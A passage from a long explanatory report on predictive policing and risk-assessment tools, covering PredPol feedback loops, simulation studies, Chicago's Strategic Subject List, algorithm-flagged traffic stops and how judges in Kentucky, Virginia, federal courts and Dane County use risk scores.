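| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

With half the weight on reports, the distortion almost disappears for districts this similar, but it is larger when crime rates differ more. If the rates were 10% and 20%, B should get 67% of the patrols but would get 73%.

### Drug crime and PredPol's answer

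The best-known demonstration of the feedback loop used drug crime, which police mostly discover themselves. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records and compared the results with a synthetic population of likely drug users, built from public health data. The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys find that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. Ensign and colleagues recount that when Lum and Isaac also assumed that extra patrols would discover extra crimes, the predictions moved well away from the true pattern of drug use and kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

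PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that the company advises police agencies not to use its software for offences that have no clear victim and depend on officers' discretion, such as drug crimes. But he said that agencies make their own decisions, and The Markup found nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions in Piscataway, New Jersey. The Oakland simulation therefore models a use that the company advised against but did not prevent.

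Feedback loops are less of a concern for burglary and car theft. Victims usually report these crimes themselves, so an extra patrol is unlikely to add many records. But victims' reports can be skewed too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crimes for Bogotá and removed some to match each district's reporting rate. Two prediction models then placed too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom reported crime. Using only victims' reports would keep patrols' own records out of the predictions, but it could leave some neighbourhoods with too little protection.

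### Which neighbourhoods PredPol flagged

For its 2021 analysis, The Markup obtained predictions that PredPol had left on an unsecured server. It examined 5.9 million of them, covering 38 US cities and counties between 2018 and 2021, and compared their locations with census data on block groups. These block groups contained 28 blocks on average, whereas each prediction covered about one block.

For each of 38 jurisdictions, The Markup compared the 5% of block groups that received the most predictions with the jurisdiction as a whole. These most-targeted areas had a higher share of Black residents in 25 jurisdictions, of Latino residents in 21, and of low-income households in 27. In 28 jurisdictions, the white share of residents was higher in the least-targeted areas than in the jurisdiction as a whole.

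The link with race was fairly weak across all block groups. In the median jurisdiction, the number of predictions had a correlation of 0.16 with the Black share of residents, 0.14 with the Latino share, −0.26 with the white share and 0.27 with the share of households earning under $45,000. Using large areas may have hidden some of the disparity. A smaller analysis looked at blocks within 46 mostly white block groups with stable populations. In 36 of these block groups, predictions fell most often on blocks with more Black or Latino residents.

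MacDonald replied that the software had no demographic data, and that places got more patrol boxes because their residents reported more crime. The Markup's analysis cannot rule out this explanation, because it compared predictions with where people live, not where crimes occurred, but the reply does not settle the matter either. In all 11 departments that supplied detailed arrest data, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction overall, which could reflect more crime, heavier policing or both.

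At one public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas, PredPol predicted 3,276 assaults in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, only four of them for assault or domestic violence. Most of the others were for outstanding warrants or drug possession. Critics fear that repeatedly sending officers to one place will lead to arrests like these, but The Markup could not establish whether the predictions had brought officers to the complex. The company said that Jacksonville had set up too many shifts, which produced duplicate predictions.

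Predictions can only start a feedback loop if officers follow them. Plainfield's records show that officers responded to fewer than 2% of its predictions, although the records may be incomplete. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most predicted locations. The Markup found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests in the departments it could check.

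A study of Indianapolis led by one of PredPol's founders estimated how much patrol different groups would face if police followed the software. Latino residents would have faced two to four times as much as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap that made the predictions somewhat less accurate, but PredPol did not adopt it. MacDonald said the change would reduce protection in the neighbourhoods where people were most often victims of crime. That argument is reasonable if patrols prevent crime, but residents may still face more stops and arrests.

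### The Los Angeles trials

In the Los Angeles experiments, officers on patrol received maps of boxes. The algorithm selected the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a crime analyst selected them on the other days. Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had founded PredPol, estimated in 2015 that patrols in the algorithm's boxes reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols in the analysts' boxes had no significant effect.

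In 2018 Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used the trial to test for racial bias in arrests. They found no significant difference in arrests by race or ethnicity between days when patrols followed the algorithm's predictions and days when they followed the analysts' predictions.

This is good evidence that, in the short term, the software did not worsen racial disparities in arrests much more than analysts did. It does not show that either method was fair, because the analysts may have sent police to the same overpoliced neighbourhoods. The design was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because the two methods alternated in the same divisions, and crimes that officers discovered on days using one method could influence where the other later sent them.

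### What happened in flagged boxes

Jabri compared flagged boxes on the maps police saw with similar boxes that police were not shown. When the jurisdiction added burglary to the software's inputs, officers began receiving new maps, but the software kept producing the old version in the background. Boxes on the old maps therefore had patrol instructions before the change and usually none after it, although the software selected them in the same way throughout. Jabri also adjusted for each box's usual crime level, its recent crimes, and whether it was on the new map.

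Flagging a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, compared with an average of 9.3. Crime still fell when Jabri counted the eight surrounding boxes as well, so there was no sign that offenders had moved next door. However, the 95% confidence interval for the main estimate runs from almost no reduction to 5.8 fewer incidents. A second method, which compared boxes just above and below the flagging cut-off, gave a larger estimate of 5.0 fewer incidents.

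Deterrence can reverse the feedback loop. If patrols prevent burglaries and robberies, a flagged box produces fewer records and falls in the ranking. But reports of gunfire, which the software also used, rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, possibly because residents were more willing to call when officers were near or because officers heard the shots themselves. Traffic incidents also rose, though the evidence is weaker. The jurisdiction did not use traffic incidents for its predictions, but Piscataway did. Whether patrols raise or lower future predictions in a place therefore depends on which offences a department includes.

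The racial disparity in arrests for serious violent crime widened. These are Jabri's estimates for flagged boxes and the eight boxes around each of them:

| Arrests for serious violent crime per 1,000 boxes per shift | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected without flagging | 0.94 | 1.95 |
| Effect of flagging | −0.64 | +0.47 |
| Percentage change | −68% | +24% |

The difference between the two percentage changes is statistically significant, but the increase in arrests of Black people is not. The clearest change is that police arrested fewer white people. Patrols may have deterred white offenders more, or officers may have treated Black and white suspects differently, and arrest counts alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. For serious property crime, arrests appeared to fall in both groups, with no significant difference between them. For traffic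 incidents, the disparity widened because police appeared to arrest more Black people.

These results are compatible with those from Los Angeles because Brantingham and colleagues compared software with human analysts, whereas Jabri compared places that police were instructed to patrol with places that they were not. Concentrated patrols in general, including those directed by analysts, could therefore have caused the wider disparity in Jabri's data.

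### Two simulations from 2026

Semsar and colleagues simulated what would happen if Baltimore used PredPol or hot-spot policing for 300 days. Hot-spot policing sends officers to the places where past crimes are most concentrated. They simulated one version of it that used the past month's crimes and another that used about a year's. They ran eight scenarios, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults) and whether residents reported any crimes.

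Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so one officer would detect half the crimes and three would detect 87.5%. In half the scenarios, residents also reported 40% of crimes. Every night the software added the detected and reported crimes to its records and used them to place officers the next day, which created a feedback loop.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. In six of the eight, it had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. But much of its advantage over ordinary hot-spot policing came from using a longer history of crime data. In further runs with different reporting rates, the hot-spot method detected 23% more crime with a year's data than with a month's, and PredPol detected only 4.6% more than the hot-spot method with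 a year's data.

PredPol's early lead also eroded, and on the last day the long-history hot-spot method detected the most crime in six of the eight scenarios. Police became more unevenly distributed across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios under PredPol, compared with six under the one-month method and three under the long-history method. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol could become the less fair system over a longer period. The evidence that PredPol amplifies inequality faster is stronger for inequality between neighbourhoods than for inequality by race, because the methods' ranking on racial inequality changed with the reporting rate.

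PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods over time when it used data on aggravated assaults, but mostly towards white ones when it used data on all crimes. With all crimes, the most overpoliced areas included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mainly white. White neighbourhoods had a larger share of total crime than of aggravated assaults, which probably explains part of this shift. Even so, Black neighbourhoods received more policing on average in most of the simulations.

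Barman and Barman (2026), in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, simulated patrols in Baltimore and Chicago with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that learns to produce examples resembling its training data. The network generated 60 patrol locations similar to those of recorded crimes. Barman and Barman then used neighbourhood demographics to assign each crime to a racial group, and divided the share of crimes that patrols detected among Black residents by the share detected among white residents.

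| City and year | Average ratio of Black to white detection rates |
|---|---|
| Baltimore, 2017 | 0.95 |
| Baltimore, 2018 | 0.08 |
| Baltimore, 2019 | 15,714 |
| Chicago, 2022 | 0.22 |

The 2019 ratio of 15,714 is less dramatic than it looks, because the average difference between the two detection rates that year was only 1.6 percentage points. A difference that small can produce such a ratio only if the white rate is about one in a million. Baltimore recorded only about 4,000 crimes a month, so the simulated patrols presumably detected no crimes among white residents in many months. A separate test with the same city, year and settings produced the opposite result, a ratio of about 0.08, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The disparities were large in several runs, but the simulation is too unstable to show how large they would be in practice.

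The two studies also differ in what they assume and measure:

| | Semsar and colleagues | Barman and Barman |
|---|---|---|
| How patrols are placed | PredPol's formula or a hot-spot map | A neural network that imitates the locations of recorded crimes |
| Training data | Past crimes, updated daily with those detected or reported in the simulation | Each month's actual crime records |
| Feedback from patrols to predictions | Yes | No |
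| Chance that one officer detects a crime | 50% anywhere in the neighbourhood | 85% within 700 feet |
| Racial disparity | Police presence, including relative to crime | Share of crimes detected |

Because Barman and Barman train on actual records each month, the crimes their simulated patrols detect never influence later patrols. Their results can show that a model distributes patrols unevenly, but not that a feedback loop makes the disparity grow. They also report smaller disparities when police learned of crimes through residents' reports, and suggest that these reports partly correct the loop. But their simulation gives every crime the same 52.1% chance of being reported, so it leaves out differences in reporting between neighbourhoods.

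The studies also treat police attention differently. Semsar and colleagues call a neighbourhood overpoliced if its share of officers exceeds its share of crime. In Barman and Barman's Chicago results, patrols detect too few crimes in Black neighbourhoods, which would mean too little protection. In a test on Baltimore, adding artificial crimes to balance the training data by race reversed the disparity, from a ratio of 0.51 to 3.11, because a fixed number of officers could cover one area only by leaving another.

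Both simulations treat recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, and neither allows patrols to deter crime. If patrols deter as much serious crime as Jabri's estimates suggest, a heavily patrolled neighbourhood would have fewer burglaries and robberies to detect, and the feedback loop in Semsar and colleagues' simulation could be weaker for those crimes.

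## Judging individuals by statistics about others

Some people would object to a risk assessment tool even if it were calibrated, had equal error rates and learned from perfect crime records. They believe a person should answer for what they did, whereas a risk score depends on what other people did. The argument runs:

1. Punishing or suspecting someone requires reasons that concern that person.
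2. A risk score gives reasons that concern only a class, the people who share that person's recorded traits.
3. So a risk score cannot justify punishing or suspecting anyone.

### Testing the premises

A standard example in legal philosophy supports the first premise in the case of punishment. A camera films 100 prisoners in a yard. Ninety-nine join in killing a guard and one refuses, but the film is too blurred to show which one refused. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet hardly anyone thinks a court could convict one of them on that figure. Courts do convict on eyewitness testimony, which is often less reliable. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the difference is causal. A witness names a prisoner because she saw him attack, whereas the 99% figure would be the same for the man who refused.

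The premise is less convincing when applied to suspicion. Police could reasonably question all 100 prisoners, since questioning people does not mean blaming them and might clear the innocent man. The state needs stronger reasons specific to a person when it imposes more on that person.

The claim that a score concerns only a class is partly wrong, because eight of the PSA's nine factors describe the defendant's own charges, convictions, sentences and missed hearings. A defendant who has skipped three hearings has little reason to complain that the court is judging him by other people's behaviour. But the tool needs other people's records to turn three missed hearings into a probability. That probability describes a class, unlike the label on one of Hedden's coins, and an equally accurate model might put the same defendant on the other side of the threshold.

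All evidence relies to some extent on generalisations from other cases. A jury believes a witness partly because people with a clear view are usually right about what they saw. If courts could not use such generalisations, they could not convict anybody.

A narrower version of the premise avoids this problem by requiring that a fact reflect something the person did or chose. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson similarly argues that treating people as individuals means giving weight to the choices through which they have shaped their lives. Missed hearings would usually pass this test, but a parent's imprisonment, which is on the COMPAS questionnaire, would not, nor would age, one of the strongest predictors.

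Even someone's own record shows only their past choices. Unless a person has made threats or preparations, the evidence that they will commit a crime is statistical. A defendant with a 60% risk of offending can still decide not to, and about four in ten people with that risk do not offend.

### Three replies

Defenders of the tools answer that judges and officers generalise too. A judge who jails a man because he has no job is relying on a belief about unemployed people, probably without having checked it against data. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. On that view, a judge who ignores a score that predicts well treats the defendant less individually. This reply shows that a score may be no worse than a hunch, but it does not show that either justifies jailing someone.

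People can also respond to facts that no questionnaire covers. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but he has just broken his leg. Similarly, a judge who learns that a defendant missed court because he was in hospital can take that into account. But judges may also depart from a prediction because of facts that don't justify an exception.

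A second reply is that a person's own record is about them. This is a good answer for some tools, as the PSA's factors show, but COMPAS and many police models also use other information.

The third reply is that the objection applies to punishment and suspicion, not to release or help. For example, a person doesn't have to deserve drug treatment to be offered it. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) makes the related point that false positives matter less when the response is benign and cheap, but can be a huge problem when it is invasive.

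Using a score to release people can be hard to separate from using it to jail them. Suppose a county is jailing 1,000 people who cannot afford bail and uses a score to release the 600 with the lowest risk. The other 400 are no worse off than before. If the county then abolishes money bail but keeps the threshold, the score becomes the reason for jailing the next 400 people who score above it.

### Bail and sentencing

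At a bail hearing, the judge considers what a defendant will do if released, so a prediction is at least relevant. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court allowed courts to detain dangerous defendants before trial because the purpose was to protect the public, not to punish. The law in that case applied to serious charges and required a full hearing and clear and convincing evidence. On a similar principle, the state may quarantine travellers who have been exposed to a disease but have done nothing wrong. Still, jail feels much like punishment to defendants awaiting trial, whom the law presumes innocent.

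At sentencing, the court already has proof of what the defendant did, and much of its task is to decide what punishment the act deserves. Suppose two men commit identical burglaries, for which any sentence from 12 to 24 months would be fair. One has a 30% risk of reoffending and gets 12 months, and the other has a 60% risk and gets 24. The second man serves an extra year because of a crime he might never commit. Some theorists accept this as long as both sentences stay within the deserved range.

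Age makes the conflict sharper, because youth raises a risk score but courts usually treat it as a reason to blame someone less. A judge who gives an 18-year-old a longer sentence because of a high score may therefore be punishing her for being young, which should count in her favour.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but required a warning that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals. The objection to judging people by statistics is strongest when a score lengthens a sentence. It is weaker at bail, although a mistake there can jail someone who has not been convicted.

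### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police began using models in 2012 to predict who would be involved in gun violence. The Illinois Institute of Technology designed them with federal funding. According to Saunders and colleagues, the first version estimated a person's risk of being murdered from two counts of their links to past homicide victims.

Suppose police arrest Dan and Eli together, and someone later murders Eli. Dan then has a first-degree link to a victim. If police have also arrested Frank with Dan, Frank has a second-degree link. The model added up each person's links over five years, giving more weight to recent ones, and each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. Some estimates were thousands of times the general public's risk, so the developers capped the score at "500+".

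Each district was supposed to receive the names of its 20 highest scorers and everyone who scored 500 or more, but headquarters adjusted the names using its own intelligence. Of the 426 people on the list of 26 March 2013, 96% were male and 77% were Black. They were about 23 years old on average and had an average of 19 earlier arrests.

Dan's score rose because somebody killed Eli, which was not Dan's choice. That would matter little if police used the list only to protect him, but headquarters gave commanders almost no guidance on how to use it, and most commanders told their officers to make contact with the people listed. In one district, the commander or a deputy visited those people with someone from a non-profit group that arranged services.

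Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation compared the people on the list with similar people who had links to homicide victims but were not on it. Over the following year, the people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. Homicides in the city fell, but the decline had begun months before the list came out.

Only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list. Those three were 0.7% of the people listed, while 0.4% of the 17,754 unlisted people with a link were killed. At the lower rate, one or two people on the list would have been killed, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

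People on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting as similar people who were not on it. This estimate is based on only nine arrested people from the list and was the only significant result among five outcomes, so the true effect could be much smaller. The department told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked for possible suspects on this list of likely victims.

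The models improved, and the developers reported that 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores under a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined the last two of the six versions, which predicted whether someone would shoot or be shot. Their inputs included age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence and weapons offences, and the number of times the person had been a victim of a shooting or assault. Most of these facts concern the person more directly than Dan's link to Eli did, though they include being a victim, which the person did not choose.

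The department scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, and by July 2018 it had scored 399,412 people. A shooting victim with no arrests got no score, which makes little sense for a programme meant to protect potential victims. Arrests raised a person's score even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a jury acquitted them.

Some people received an official warning because of their score, and department rules allowed harsher charges if police arrested them again. Commanders could also use the scores to help select people for a programme of tougher prosecution.

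The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the department had not updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One commander believed that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but 16.3% were confirmed members in the data. Police staff said no outside agency could see the scores, but the department had shared them with the sheriff, prosecutors and the mayor's office. The programme ended on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out.

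Even police contact can do harm. Spitler's *Fighting Pre-Crime?* describes a Florida case in which a programme used school records and other data to flag a boy who had committed no serious offence. Officers visited his home without warning, sometimes several times a day, until the family moved away.

### Britain's homicide prediction research

In April 2025, Statewatch disclosed that the UK Ministry of Justice had been researching whether data could predict who would commit murder. The ministry first called the work the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed it Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment. Statewatch obtained documents through freedom of information requests and reported that the data covered up to half a million people, including some with no convictions, and contained markers for mental health, addiction and self-harm. The ministry replied that it had used data only on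 people with at least one conviction, and that the project was only research into serious violence by people on probation.

Homicide is so rare that even a very good model would mostly flag people who will never kill anyone. Suppose 100 of 500,000 people will commit a homicide, and a model flags 5,000 people, including 50 of the 100. The model is 50 times as accurate as picking people at random, but 99% of those it flags will not kill anyone. A flag might justify offering someone mental health care, but using a history of self-harm to justify closer supervision would penalise people for having been ill.

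### What reasonable suspicion requires

American police may briefly stop a person if they have *reasonable suspicion*, a lower standard than the probable cause they need for an arrest. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer must be able to point to specific facts that suggest a crime, not just a hunch. The facts must also give grounds for suspecting the particular person stopped. Courts consider all the circumstances together and have not set a minimum probability.

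The Supreme Court has considered similar questions about "drug courier profiles", lists of traits that agents associated with smugglers. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), a man had arrived on an early-morning flight from a city known for cocaine, with only a shoulder bag, and kept glancing back at his companion. The court found that most of these facts described a very large number of innocent travellers. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), a man had paid $2,100 in cash for plane tickets, used a name that did not match the one listed for his phone number, and flown from Honolulu to Miami for just 48 hours. The court upheld that stop and said that the facts counted as evidence whether or not they appeared in a profile.

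By this reasoning, a score alone should not be enough, because an officer who knows only the number cannot explain what is suspicious about the person. The facts behind the score might be enough if the officer knows them and they rule out most innocent people.

Long-term predictions are also weak grounds for reasonable suspicion, which concerns a crime that has happened, is happening or is about to happen. If a person has a 29% risk of involvement in gun violence over 18 months, as Chicago's highest scorers did, the average daily risk is about 0.06%, including the risk of being the victim. Such a score gives an officer who sees the person almost no reason to think they are committing a crime. In England and Wales, the police code on stop and search does not let officers treat even a known previous conviction as a reason for a search.

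### Stops based on travel patterns

*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes how the US Border Patrol looks for suspicious journeys. Cameras record licence plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car. The police look for a traffic violation to give as the reason, and some call this a "whisper stop".

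With this method, police don't have to show that the travel pattern was suspicious. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), a traffic violation makes a stop lawful whatever the officer's real motive. The pattern may still matter later, because officers need reasonable suspicion or the driver's consent to prolong the stop for an unrelated investigation.

In 2022, sheriff's deputies in Bexar County, Texas, stopped Alek Schott at the Border Patrol's request after he drove from Houston to a town near the Mexican border and returned the next day. They held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. The deputy who stopped him said this happens "nine times out of 10". Schott sued, and a federal jury found the county liable in September 2026. According to *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026), the verdict centred on evidence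 that Schott had not committed the alleged traffic violation and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The verdict therefore does not settle whether a travel pattern can be grounds for reasonable suspicion.

Nobody outside the agency knows how accurate the flags are. One former agent told Tau and Burke that he found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. But a former official elsewhere knew of no successes based on plate patterns alone. The agency says that strict policies and constitutional protections govern its use of plate readers, but will not describe how it uses the readers.

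Some Border Patrol teams also analyse financial data. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) describes how one of these teams prompted police in Montana to stop Kyle Olson, who was carrying cannabis products. The officer told Olson that his licence plate was partly obstructed, and Olson learned of the team's role only from a document he received during his prosecution. The cannabis does not justify the stop, because courts judge suspicion by what officers knew beforehand.

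Stanley (2026), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, argues that police have moved from using plate data to investigate cars they already suspected to using it to decide which cars to suspect. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, worries that software will replace evidence and human review as the basis for stops. Agents have long had their own hunches about smugglers' routes. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a stop based on a minivan's use of a back road that smugglers took to avoid a checkpoint, along with several other suspicious signs. The agent had watched the driver and could explain each sign in court. An algorithm can check millions of drivers, and when police hide its role, no judge can decide whether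 the pattern it found justified the stop.

Courts could also restrict searches of the plate data. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that a judge suppressed evidence after a deputy began following a rental car only because it had California plates, then searched plate-reader records without a warrant. If other courts agree, police might need evidence against a particular driver before looking up where the car has been.

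## What judges do with risk scores

In most courts a risk score is only advice, so its effect depends on how judges use it. Suppose a tool correctly gives 100 Black and 100 white defendants the same low score and recommends releasing them all. If judges overrule it for 25 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white ones, the decisions are unfair even though the scores were fair. A biased tool can also make decisions less unfair. Suppose judges without a tool jail 50% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants who pose the same risk, and a tool that overstates Black defendants' risk recommends jailing 35% and 25% of them, respectively. Judges who followed it would still treat Black defendants worse, but they would jail fewer people of both races and halve the gap.

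A racial gap in jailing rates can open even when every judge ignores race. Suppose two counties each handle 1,000 defendants and jail 40% of them. In one county 90% of the defendants are white, and in the other 90% are Black. Both adopt a tool that recommends jailing 20%, but only the judges in the mostly white county follow it. Across the two counties, the jailing rate falls to 22% for white defendants and 38% for Black defendants.

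### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky has used a points score to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, and made the assessments mandatory in 2011. The Intercept (2020) reports that the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months after the change, and by more among those with low or moderate scores. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

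The effect on how many people got out of jail was smaller still. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that Kentucky's release rate rose by 4 percentage points, when full compliance with the recommendations would have raised it by 37. Some of the people who no longer had to pay would presumably have paid and been released anyway, which would explain why the release rate rose by 4 points rather than 13.

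The economist Alex Albright used Kentucky's June 2011 reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a risk prediction. Judges already received each defendant's risk level before the reform. Afterward the risk levels stayed the same, but lower-risk defendants' files also carried a recommendation for lenient bail. The recommendation increased lenient bail by 50%, even though it gave judges no new information about risk. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime faces less blame if the official advice was to release.

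Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. In an earlier analysis that The Intercept reported, judges tended to treat a moderate score as low when the defendant was white and as something higher when the defendant was Black.

Judges see charges and police accounts that the score leaves out, so some of the difference in how they treat defendants with the same score could have a legitimate basis. But the difference is hard to justify by risk alone, because Hamilton's later figures for Kentucky, which come from a different tool (the PSA), show slightly lower rearrest rates for Black defendants than for white defendants in every risk band.

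### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 to help judges find low-risk offenders whom they could divert from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Their working paper helps explain these results. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, so prison time moved from some people to others. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

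According to *Man and machine*, a defendant's age, marital status, job and race predicted when Virginia judges would deviate from the risk tool. Age, marital status and job were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants got longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend. This leniency sets aside one of the tool's strongest predictors, but it need not be a mistake in prediction, since courts usually blame young offenders less.

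*Man and machine* also describes a simulation in which judges always followed the diversion recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This result would have served the Virginia legislature's main aim, which was to imprison fewer low-risk people.

*Judging Risk* combines data on judges' decisions with a survey of their attitudes and finds that judges often fail to use risk assessment tools consistently.

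A study led by Yi-Jen Ho, a management scientist at Tulane, gives a more favourable account of Virginia. It examined more than 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that a recommendation for an alternative punishment raised low-risk offenders' likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Jail terms fell by nearly a month on average. These results and Stevenson and Doleac's can both be true, because helping people whom the tool recommends for diversion need not reduce total incarceration if judges become harsher with everyone else.

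Ho also concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with 25.7% when the judge jailed them anyway. This comparison is weak evidence, because judges choose whom to jail. For example, judges might accept the recommendation for 70 of 100 offenders and jail the other 30 because of something alarming in their files. If the first group would reoffend at 14% and the second at 25.7% whatever the sentence, diverting all 100 would leave the overall rate at 17.5%, though it would spare 30 people jail. Jail may make people more likely to reoffend, but comparing these two percentages cannot separate that effect from the effect of the judges' selection.

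Ho's results on race resemble Albright's. Judges sentenced Black and white defendants about equally harshly on the basis of their scores alone, but they turned down recommendations for alternatives more often when the offender was Black. Black offenders were 6% less likely than similar white offenders to get probation, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. Judges had treated women more leniently than men, and the tool did narrow that gap. Ho suggests that judges pause and reconsider before departing from a recommendation. A court could also require written reasons for departures, which would make it possible to check whether the reasons differ for Black and white defendants.

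### Two decades of federal recommendations

The largest study of this kind suggests the opposite. In the federal courts, pretrial officers recommend release or detention to a magistrate judge, and since 2009 they have had a tool called the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA). *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations* (Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya, 2024) examined 653,643 cases with Black or white defendants from October 2004 to March 2024. Lowenkamp is one of the tool's developers. For each month, the study divided the share of Black defendants whom officers recommended detaining by the share for white defendants. A straight line fitted to these ratios falls from 1.68 to 1.17.

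The study reports a 75% fall in disparity, meaning that the excess over equal treatment shrank from 68% to 17%. The ratio itself fell by about 30%, from 1.68 to 1.17. The 1.68 comes from fitting a single straight line to a trend whose slope changed. In the study's more detailed model, the ratio starts at 1.56 and ends at 1.18, so the excess fell by about 69%.

That second model allows for breaks at two dates. The first is October 2011, when officers first completed the PTRA before the hearing in more than half of cases. The disparity ratio rose slightly until then, dropped by 0.08 at once, and began a steady decline. The second is July 2014, when PTRA work began to count in officers' official workload, and there was no significant further change. The timing fits with the tool having made recommendations more even. But the sudden drop is only about a fifth of the total fall, and its confidence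 interval runs from almost zero to 0.16. Many other things could have produced the gradual decline that makes up the rest.

Several other things were changing. Lowenkamp and colleagues cite an estimate that the national disparity between Black and white imprisonment fell by 40% over two decades. In August 2010 Congress reduced the difference between penalties for crack and powder cocaine, a difference that had mostly affected Black defendants. In August 2013 the Attorney General told prosecutors to avoid charges that triggered mandatory minimum sentences for low-level drug offenders. The study's additional models gave similar results after controlling for the shares of violent charges, firearms charges, and charges that can carry a presumption of detention. The control for presumption of detention captures some drug cases but would not capture every effect of the new policies.

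The ratio of Black to white detention recommendation rates can fall because officers become harsher with everyone. If they recommend detaining 30% of white and 50% of Black defendants, the ratio is 1.67. If they later recommend detaining 60% and 70%, it is 1.17, although both groups are worse off. *The Federal Pretrial RAT*, a critical account of the PTRA, points out that federal release rates fell while the tool was in use. Immigration cases, in which officers almost always recommend detaining undocumented defendants, probably explain part of that fall, and the racial study leaves out Hispanic defendants. Lowenkamp and colleagues also controlled for the detention rate and found much the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the ratio fell only because detention rose, but it does not show that Black defendants spent less time in jail.

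The study also does not examine judges' decisions. Judges agree with officers' recommendations 87% of the time, so the recommendations matter a great deal, but judges could reintroduce disparity in the remaining 13%. Because the tool reached the whole system, the analysis cannot compare courts that had it with courts that did not. The data cover 93 districts, so a stronger test could compare those where officers adopted the PTRA early with those where they adopted it late.

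A related simulation, which Lowenkamp and colleagues summarise, estimated that releasing people strictly according to the PTRA would cut detention by 39% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. A tool can offer this kind of gain if decisions without it are harsh and unequal, but the estimate assumes that judges strictly follow a tool's recommendations, which judges in Kentucky and Virginia did not do.

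### The trial in Dane County

Random assignment removes most of these doubts. In the Dane County trial, the judge saw the PSA only if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed the first 1,891 cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge released 705 people without cash bail with the PSA and 705 without it.

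The identical totals hide some movement, which becomes visible when the counts from that study are set beside those that Ben-Michael and colleagues give for agreement between the judge and the tool:

| Share of defendants given cash bail | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
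| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| White | 23.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-white | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| All | 25.2% | 25.6% |

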